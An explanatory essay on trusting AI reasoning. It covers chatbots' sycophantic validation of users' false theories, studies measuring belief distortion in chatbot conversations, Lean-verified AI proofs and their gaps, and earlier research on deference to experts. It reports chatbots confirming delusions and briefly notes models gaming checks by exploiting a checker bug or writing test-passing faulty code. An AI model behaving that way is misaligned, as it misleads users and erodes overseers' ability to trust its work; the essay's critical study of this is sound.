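The experiment is the best causal evidence that a chatbot's agreement can raise confidence in a false idea. But participants played for only a few minutes with nothing at stake, and they could not consult anyone else. The experiment cannot show how often the same process leads someone to a false theory of physics.

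### Checks for a supposed breakthrough

By late 2025, enough people had contacted scientists and forums about such theories that the writer eggsyntax published advice for them on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists typical warning signs. The theory's author has published no peer-reviewed research in the field, the theory combines several fields under new terms, and words such as "quantum", "recursive" and "fractal" appear often. The chatbot may also have praised both the idea and its author, or treated doubt as a sign that the idea is valid.

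The post proposes three checks, starting with the cheapest:

- Give a written account of the theory to a leading model that has not seen it before, with memory turned off, and ask for a critical analysis. The request should not reveal who wrote the theory, because models are more likely to approve of a user's own work. The author should decide in advance how much weight to give the answer.
- State a specific hypothesis, record publicly what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
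- Write the shortest possible version for specialists, with the data and the results of the first two checks.

The first check resembles what Brooks did with Gemini but protects better against flattery. The post warns people not to take the criticism back to the original chatbot, which will probably persuade them that the criticism is mistaken. The post gives no figures for how often the check approves nonsense or rejects sound work.

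In the comments, Charlie Steiner objects that much good science involves no new hypothesis or experiment, and that the post's standards could seem designed to exclude people. He suggests asking whether the author knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work to make the idea useful to others. Eggsyntax largely agrees, but replies that people fooled by a chatbot would assume any exception applied to them. Many of the theories eggsyntax has read make no claim precise enough to test.

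Eggsyntax writes that scientists are receiving "an unprecedented number of claimed breakthroughs", but the available counts do not separate amateurs from other researchers. The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system* describes an analysis of more than two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The analysis linked using language models to as many as 60% more manuscripts. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that AI-assisted papers cite a wider range of work, though the researchers could not tell whether the citations were appropriate. If AI helps trained scientists write this much more, it probably helps amateurs write more too. A rise in submitted theories may therefore come partly from people who already had a theory and can now write it up.

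LessWrong publishes its rejected posts with the moderators' reasons, one of which is that the author seems to be in a "sycophancy trap". Counting the posts rejected for that reason each month would give a rough measure of how common the problem is on one forum. A journal or preprint server could similarly count submissions from people with no research affiliation or earlier publications.

### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

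Anthropic has data on a much wider range of false beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One category, reality distortion potential, covers conversations that could lead a user to false beliefs. The potential is mild if Claude fails to correct a small factual error, moderate if it validates questionable beliefs, and severe if it confirms delusions or invents information.

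Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on the belief. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended, so counting only users who expressed regret would leave them out.

The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the user proposed a claim and Claude confirmed it, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED" in capitals. Claude seldom invented the false belief itself. In most groups of moderate and severe cases, the distortion grew as the user built on each confirmation, which also happened with Brooks. The researchers' examples mostly involve persecution or a spiritual mission, and conversations about science and technology carried much less risk than those about relationships.

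The rates for such rare events are uncertain. The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this standard allows it to confuse moderate with severe. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. It also misses users who adopt a belief without writing anything that shows it. Counting conversations gives little weight to someone like Brooks, whose thousands of exchanges might appear as only a few conversations.

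Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation. This finding comes from a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The ratings also reflect how users felt at the time. Brooks would probably have rated ChatGPT highly in his second week and very poorly in his fourth. A company that trains a model on immediate ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that misled him.

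### People who might have believed anyway

Mathematicians and physicists received homemade proofs and theories of everything by post long before chatbots existed, and some people who now develop a theory with ChatGPT would once have developed it alone. Nolan reports an estimate of at least 17 cases like Brooks's by October 2025, but the known cases are a selected group. The Times learned of Brooks because he had posted about his experience on Reddit. Users who lost interest in a wild idea when a chatbot raised an objection do not appear in the news.

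Mental illness may explain some cases. Columbia Magazine reports that researchers see no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect the people affected were already close to serious illness. Santa Clara University quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. But any group of 800 million includes many people with these conditions, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

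Brooks fits this explanation imperfectly, since he had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use might have contributed. His therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. Morrin, whose team analysed reported cases, said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the cases showed clear delusional beliefs but none of the hallucinations or disordered thoughts typical of schizophrenia. Brooks's friends also became excited about the theory, and his best friend told him he "might be onto something", so a person could be drawn in without spending 14 hours a day with ChatGPT.

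Newer models may object more. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT pushed back. In another test, described in an article from McGill University, researchers took eight models through 16 delusional scenarios and found that some protected users better than others. Each scenario lasted 12 turns, compared with more than 5,000 exchanges in Brooks's case, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Pushing back against delusions is also easier than volunteering evidence against a plausible guess, which the ordinary GPT-5.1 seldom did effectively in Batista and Griffiths's game.

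Some amateur theories will be right. Eggsyntax added a note to the LessWrong post saying that a language model's help doesn't make an idea invalid, and AI systems have since proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. A scientist who ignores every AI-assisted submission from an outsider will save time but sometimes miss a real result. In mathematics, an amateur can submit a formal proof verified by a program, which makes the author's credentials much less important. A theory in physics still has to be tested by comparing its predictions with measurements.

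### Testing whether chatbots create the beliefs

The transcript is good evidence that Brooks's belief began in the conversation, since he started with a basic question about pi and no theory to defend. Similar records from other people could show whether they had a theory before the conversation or developed it there. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs to study such spirals. But logs cannot show whether the same person would have found another false theory without a chatbot.

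A randomised trial could test whether chatbots' sycophancy leads users to believe in unsupported scientific theories. A company could give some users its standard model and others a version that challenges extraordinary claims, then survey both groups weeks later about what they believe. The survey would need to include people who had stopped using the chatbot, because believers might leave for a more agreeable one. The group with the standard model should contain more believers if sycophancy creates the beliefs, and about as many as the other group if chatbots only attract people who would have held such beliefs anyway.

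Such a trial would need to be large, but not impractically large. If 0.048% of users with the standard model adopted a distorted belief and the other version halved that rate, a trial with about 98,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic classified 15 times that number of conversations from a single week.

Companies' past changes to their chatbots offer weaker evidence, but at no extra risk to users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. If flattery leads people to develop theories, those who used ChatGPT heavily on those days should have been more likely to start one than equally heavy users a month earlier. OpenAI would have to search its records to check this.

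Another man's recovery suggests a further intervention to test. James was convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot until he read Brooks's story in the Times and, a few paragraphs in, recognised his own experience (Michigan Public, 2026). A company could show a short account of such a case to a random half of users whose conversations have begun to include claims of world-changing discoveries, then compare how many in each half consult somebody else.

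## AI proofs in mathematics and who checks them

A mathematical theorem, unlike a theory in physics, does not have to be tested against measurements. Mathematicians start from axioms and definitions, and if every step follows from what came before, the conclusion follows too. Mathematics is therefore a limiting case for over-reliance, because reasoning that nobody has compared with the world can still be completely trustworthy, provided that a person or a computer program has checked each step.

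AI now writes proofs much faster than people can read them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and held back the AI's 250,000-page written draft. Reading that draft at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. The proof he published is 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, and a computer can check it without anyone reading it.

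### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. There are usually too many steps to check by hand, so a computer does it, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m)
    (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) : ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
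  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if a is twice some number m, and b is twice some number n, then a + b is twice some number k. The other three lines prove it by taking m and n from the assumptions, setting k to m + n, replacing a with 2 × m and b with 2 × n, and applying Nat.mul_add, the rule that 2 × (m + n) equals 2 × m + 2 × n. If the proof set k to m × n instead, the two sides would not match and Lean would report an error.

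A small program called the kernel checks each step this way, however long the proof is. The result doesn't depend on how fluent or confident the wording is, or on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

The kernel can have bugs, however. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited an error in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account. A model rewarded for passing a check may find such bugs, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. But anyone can rerun an old proof on the corrected kernel to see whether it still passes.

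### What people still have to read

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example in one line:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

This Lean statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. Nobody could prove it, and anyone who tried would discover the mistake.

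A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Fermat's Last Theorem requires n to be greater than 2. If someone added the condition that n is at most 2, no number could meet both conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof that had nothing to do with the theorem. An AI could also assume the hard part of a proof as an extra axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and Rute (2025), writing on a forum for Lean users, includes this among the usual checks of a large AI proof. He adds that passing these checks does not show that the statement is correct.

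Reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI wrote the library that contains them, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistake in one of them would probably have made the theorem false.

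### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and rules that each link two of them. Once one variable in a rule has a value, only one value of the other satisfies it. For example, let x, y and z each be 0, 1 or 2, with 2 + 1 wrapping around to 0, and let the rules be y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1. Starting from x = 0 gives y = 1 and z = 2, which satisfies all three. If the last rule were x = z + 2, no choice of values would satisfy more than two of them.

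When a solution to every rule exists, finding it is easy, because one can guess x, work out the rest and try again if the guess fails. The conjecture concerns puzzles where some rules have to be broken. For any small numbers ε and δ, if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish

- puzzles where some choice of values satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules
- puzzles where no choice satisfies more than a share δ.

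A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. When ε and δ are both 1%, it is NP-hard even to tell a puzzle that can be almost completely solved from one that can barely be solved at all.

The result sets limits on many practical algorithms. The Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

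The proof came with a Lean certificate, but the next day Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by a human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the paper was so badly written that no one could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and its central construction was new and bizarre. She had to ask a GPT model what one component was supposed to do, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper.

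### Believing a proof one cannot follow

It is reasonable for specialists and the public to believe that the conjecture is true, even though specialists could not follow this proof when it appeared and most people will never be able to. OpenAI published the Lean files, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run them, and a false certificate would be easy to expose. The formal statement is far shorter than the proof, and people who have spent years on the conjecture can read it and check that it expresses the conjecture correctly.

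Hardwig defended deference only where the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence. Here the chain ends with a computation that many people can repeat, which serves the same purpose. A reader doesn't have to trust the model, its prose or the company that trained it. If OpenAI had released only the paper, a layperson would have had pages of technical language and no way to judge them, much as Allan Brooks did.

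Some mathematicians want more than formal verification. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knows a theorem is true until he had studied the proof and convinced himself. That standard is sensible for a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas on another problem, because a certificate does not explain them. It is too strict for most other people, because they would then know hardly any advanced mathematics.

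Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported three days after OpenAI's release that the company claimed formal verification for only about 42% of the papers. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

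Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the code may not cover its main result. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems (13%) does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Readers told that a result has a Lean proof should therefore find out whether an expert has compared the formal statement with the paper.

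Without a formal proof, a non-specialist has good reason to suspend judgement until experts have read the paper. An expert may fail to identify a specific flaw in a paper without finding it correct. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that he could not identify one in several papers in his field because they were too vague to count as proofs.

### When the authors do the checking

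Authors can also do more of the checking themselves. For example, three researchers might ask an AI for a faster algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. Such a tree is the shortest network that connects a set of points, such as the layout that links every town in a region with the least cable.

The AI's draft contains all the main ideas but is long and hard to follow. The researchers check every step, correct the errors and publish a simpler version under their own names.

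Human readers are more likely than Lean to miss a wrong step, so their approval alone is weaker evidence that a proof is correct. But people who have simplified a proof can explain it and answer questions about it, and the shorter version is easier for the next reader to check. Lean had checked the steps of the Unique Games proof, but at first nobody could explain them. The two methods can be combined, and a clear explanation would also make it easier to notice if the wrong statement had been formalized.

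### Old solutions announced as new

An announcement of a proof can be wrong even if the proof is correct. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom set up a website in 2023 to keep track of them, according to Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems*. The site listed a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution, even if someone had already solved it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions, and Weil deleted the post.

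GPT-5's work was useful because the solutions were real and Bloom had not known about them. The false premise came from a person who misunderstood what "open" meant on a website. The episode is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance on AI reasoning, but it shows a limit of checking proofs. Lean would have accepted formal versions of all ten solutions, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Checking the papers' publication dates or asking Bloom would have revealed the mistake in minutes.

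The same gap has appeared with new results. The AI Architect describes a complaint by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University that an AI proof about sphere packing reused an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it. Miller discovered this by reading the proof.

The 2025 mistake is also weak evidence of what AI could do a few months later. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

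### Rules for authors

Universities and conferences have long treated a difficult paper as a sign that its authors understand the subject. AI has made that sign less reliable. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted new rules for 2027 because people can now use AI to produce papers on important problems without understanding them.

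STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* limits each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names and agree to the publication of every submission, which discourages unfinished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality. Authors may use AI too, but they must disclose any substantial use.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work on camera. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The video tests understanding more than correctness, and it is an imperfect test because an author could rehearse a script written by an AI. A few live questions from a specialist would be harder to prepare for.

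In November 2026 STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member has about 50 papers to read, up from about 24 for 800 papers. The list doesn't show how many authors understand their own results. STOC could give a rough idea by publishing how many papers it rejects because of the video.

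Hiring committees can no longer take a long list of recent papers as evidence that a candidate understands the subject. They could read only a few of the papers and question the candidate closely about each. Candidates would then gain less from publishing many proofs they cannot explain.

Mathematicians have also put pressure on the companies. Nine leading researchers formed an independent advisory group, AGMAI, after OpenAI approached some of them about a board of its own. The group is unpaid and advises companies on how to release results, but it cannot enforce its advice. Another association, with over 800 members, called for a boycott of OpenAI after the October release, according to Quanta Magazine. One topologist complained in the magazine that mathematicians now had to either check everything OpenAI produced or concede that the company had proved all the conjectures.

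### Proofs about software

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013, originally to prove software correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A proof can cover every input of a given kind, rather than just the ones a test runs. But such proofs used to take years of expert work. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

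An AI that can write millions of lines of Lean could make such proofs much easier to produce. For example, it might prove that a software library (code that other programs reuse) never causes a crash through a memory error. If the library had a bug that could cause such a crash, no proof would pass Lean's check until someone fixed the bug. A user of the library could then believe the proven claim for the same reason that a non-specialist can believe the Unique Games theorem.

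The specification, a precise description of what the program must do, is the counterpart of the theorem's statement, and it can leave out something important. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of prices and proves that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same prices as the input, each the same number of times.

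The proof about memory errors could have gaps of the same kind. Its specification might cover only inputs up to a set size and programs that run one thread, or sequence of instructions, at a time. The proof would then not rule out memory errors with larger inputs or several threads. A program without memory errors can also give wrong answers, such as an incorrect total for a bill. The specification may also leave out how long a program takes, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from small differences in timing.

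Some of these omissions are reasonable. They may not matter to a developer whose program uses a single thread and only small inputs, but another developer may need the cases that the proof excludes. The checker has no information about how developers will use the library, so each developer has to compare the specification with their own program.

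## How people trusted equations, proofs and models before AI

Long before chatbots, people accepted equations, brain scans and economic models on the word of those who understood them, and mathematicians relied on one another to find errors in proofs. Research on this older trust gives a baseline for judging trust in AI. If people already accepted impressive arguments without checking them, doing the same with a chatbot may be an old habit rather than an effect of AI.

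### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether an equation impresses readers even when it makes no sense. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science, where he thought some researchers used mathematics to make their papers look impressive. He recruited 200 American adults online, all with a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They rated the quality of two real abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a prison record affects job seekers.

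Each participant saw one abstract with an extra sentence at the end that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for. Half of the participants saw the equation in the first abstract and half in the second, so the gain in the table does not depend on which abstract was better.

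| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The overall gain (95% range about 1.8 to 7.6 points) is small compared with the differences between individuals, whose gains had a standard deviation of 21 points. Having read more than 100 research reports did not protect participants from the effect. A technical degree apparently did, but Eriksson notes that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between fields.

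An equation in a real abstract is usually some evidence that the researchers built a model, and participants could not open the papers to check, so it was reasonable to give the equation a little weight. But a reader could notice without knowing any mathematics that the last sentence had nothing to do with food sharing or prison records.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Deena Weisberg and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2008 with explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the curse of knowledge to circuits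 in the frontal lobe, which does not explain why it happens.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original study by Weisberg's team, which tested 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they included it.

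Later research has mostly confirmed the effect but found it small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,088 observations, in which the average effect on people without expertise was 0.25 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a person who reads the version with neuroscience will give a higher rating than one who reads the version without it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the neuroscience made no difference. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the published literature.

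Neuroscience information raised people's satisfaction and their sense of understanding more than it changed jury verdicts or how convincing people found a claim. Brain images had even less effect. Michael et al. (2013) combined an earlier study with ten experiments of their own and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. Length may also explain part of people's satisfaction with some explanations. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a study of 322 people, found that people were more satisfied by longer explanations and by those with irrelevant neuroscience.

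In an online experiment with 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that adding neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and the effect did not differ measurably between good and bad explanations. In their classroom test, 887 German students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one (−0.04 to 0.07). The classroom test used only one finding, so it is weak evidence against the general effect.

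More worryingly, many people were poor at telling an explanation from a repetition of the facts, with or without technical language. On the online experiment's scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89, while bad ones, which only restated the facts, averaged 0.20. Even some experts gave the bad ones two or three points.

### A famous name on a mathematical argument

Mathematicians often say that a proof is equally good whoever wrote it. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) tested whether mathematicians judge arguments that way. They asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates to rate how persuasive three arguments were, from 0% to 100%. For each argument, some randomly chosen participants saw its source.

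Readers rated an informal argument about the digits of π 8 points higher on average when they saw that Timothy Gowers, a prominent mathematician, had written it. Researchers rated a visual argument for a theorem 17 points higher when it carried the name of J. E. Littlewood. Students, many of whom had learned that a picture is never a proof, rated it no higher with his name. Both groups rated a formal proof at around 80%, and learning that it came from a textbook made no measurable difference.

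The textbook might have lacked prestige, so the researchers gave 71 American mathematicians a harder proof by the famous mathematician George Pólya. His name made no measurable difference either. In a third experiment, the researchers told 214 mathematicians to use only the information in the argument, but famous names still raised ratings of the two informal arguments. For the textbook proof, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (t = 1.83), so names may have a small effect on judgements of proofs too.

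Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's name matters only when a reader is still uncertain after reading the argument. One participant gave a good reason for this, saying that a reputable mathematician would presumably tell readers about any evidence against the claim. The name is then evidence about what the argument might have left out. This is close to Hardwig's condition for rational deference, that the listener has good reasons to think the speaker has done the necessary work.

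Their explanation also predicts that an author's name will influence readers when a proof is too long or difficult for them to judge themselves. They did not test this, but they give an example from the discussion of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. One mathematician thought the proof must be right because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable and other experts would have found any mistake.

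### How closely experts check a proof

Mathematicians check proofs less mechanically than Lean does. Written proofs leave out steps because a complete formal derivation would be too long to read. In a 2008 study by Keith Weber, which Inglis and Mejia-Ramos summarise, mathematicians filled in missing steps as they read, sometimes using informal arguments or trying one or more examples instead of deduction.

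Trying examples is quick, but it can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone who tried five or ten values would have no reason to doubt that it always does. At n = 40, however, it gives

40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41

Mathematicians know about such cases, and an example can still help an expert see why a step works. But an expert who uses these methods may approve a proof without deriving every line of it.

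Several of Weber's participants said they might spend longer on a doubtful step before rejecting it if the proof came from an expert rather than a student. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* found a similar difference when nine mathematicians judged six arguments in interviews. The researchers attributed the arguments either to other mathematicians or to undergraduates, and the participants' evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author.

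Trusting an expert's proof more than a student's can be sensible. If a step is missing, the expert probably knows how to fill it in, while the student may have missed the difficulty. But the same trust makes an expert's real mistakes more likely to go unnoticed.

### Heart drugs that raised deaths

In medicine, an argument can look complete and still need a test on patients. Doctors in the 1980s knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed those beats, so it seemed to follow that they would save lives. According to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s had tested whether suppressing the beats helped, but they were too small to be conclusive.

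Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reports that the trial started enrolling patients in June 1987. Patients first took a drug openly, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them the drug or a placebo. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) describes the trial's hypothesis that suppressing the beats would reduce sudden deaths.

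Journal Watch (1991) gives the final counts after an average of ten months.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. The researchers stopped giving both in April 1989 but kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they ended that part of the trial early, also because of excess deaths. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye call the early results especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat.

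Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but the conclusion did not follow from these premises. Extra beats could be a sign of a damaged heart without being what killed the patient, and a drug that removed the sign could do harm in another way. Unlike the jacket example, where the reasoning was valid but a premise was false, the fault here was in the reasoning. It was hard to see because the missing step, that removing the beats would remove the danger, seemed obvious.

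A doctor could not have found the error through experience. Among 20 such patients, a doctor could expect about 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them, a difference too small to stand out from chance. Non-fatal complications were about equally common in both groups, so they didn't reveal the error either. An individual doctor could reasonably rely on the argument, since the only effective check needed hundreds of patients and a control group. The medical profession could do that check, and it was very valuable even if most doctors felt sure of the answer, because an error would kill patients.

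### A growth figure from a spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies grew by an average of −0.1% a year when their public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the research to support cutting government spending, but few people had access to the computer file needed to check it.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the figure from public data. He asked the economists for their spreadsheet, and they sent it. In 2013 Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a corrected figure of 2.2%.

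There were three main problems. A formula in the spreadsheet left out five countries, the calculation omitted some years for which data existed, and every country counted equally however many years of high debt it had. The formula error attracted the most attention, but the other two problems mattered more. New Zealand contributed a single year, in which its economy shrank by 7.6%, and this counted as much as 19 years of British data. Its average over all five of its high-debt years was growth of 2.6%. As there were seven countries in the average, using all five years for New Zealand would by itself have raised the result by

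(2.6 + 7.6) ÷ 7 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended their weighting method. They also pointed out that growth was still lower at high debt. In the corrected figures, it was about one percentage point lower than in countries with debt between 60% and 90% of national income. Neither the original nor the corrected figures show that debt slows growth, because slow growth can also cause debt to build up.

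Nobody could have found the formula error by reading the published paper. People who cited the figure trusted two respected economists and assumed that somebody had checked the calculation. That was reasonable for an ordinary reader but less so for a government making large cuts, which could have asked an economist to reproduce the result first.

### Vigilance towards other people's arguments

People may be more guarded against expert-sounding claims than these cases suggest. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare this mix of trust and vigilance to walking down a busy street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, usually without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly.

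Some experiments seemed to show that people believe a statement first and doubt it only later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When participants were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care about the statements. They cite a later experiment in which participants did not automatically accept claims whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father".

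*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested how critically people judge an argument when they think someone else wrote it. In the first experiment, 237 participants solved five short logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their answers. On one problem, the researchers presented participants' own answer and argument as someone else's and told them they had originally given a different answer.

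In the second experiment, 174 people also had to give a quick first answer before the explanation. When people then had to justify that answer, 141 of 164 kept it, and they were not measurably more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. They became more critical when they believed the argument came from someone else.

| Own argument, presented as someone else's | Rejected in experiment 1 | Rejected in experiment 2 |
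|---|---|---|
| Supporting a right answer | 41% | 43% |
| Supporting a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| All | 56% | 58% |

People rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, which shows that they could tell the two apart and were not just distrustful in general. In the first experiment, the share of people who answered the altered problem correctly rose from 41% to 62%.

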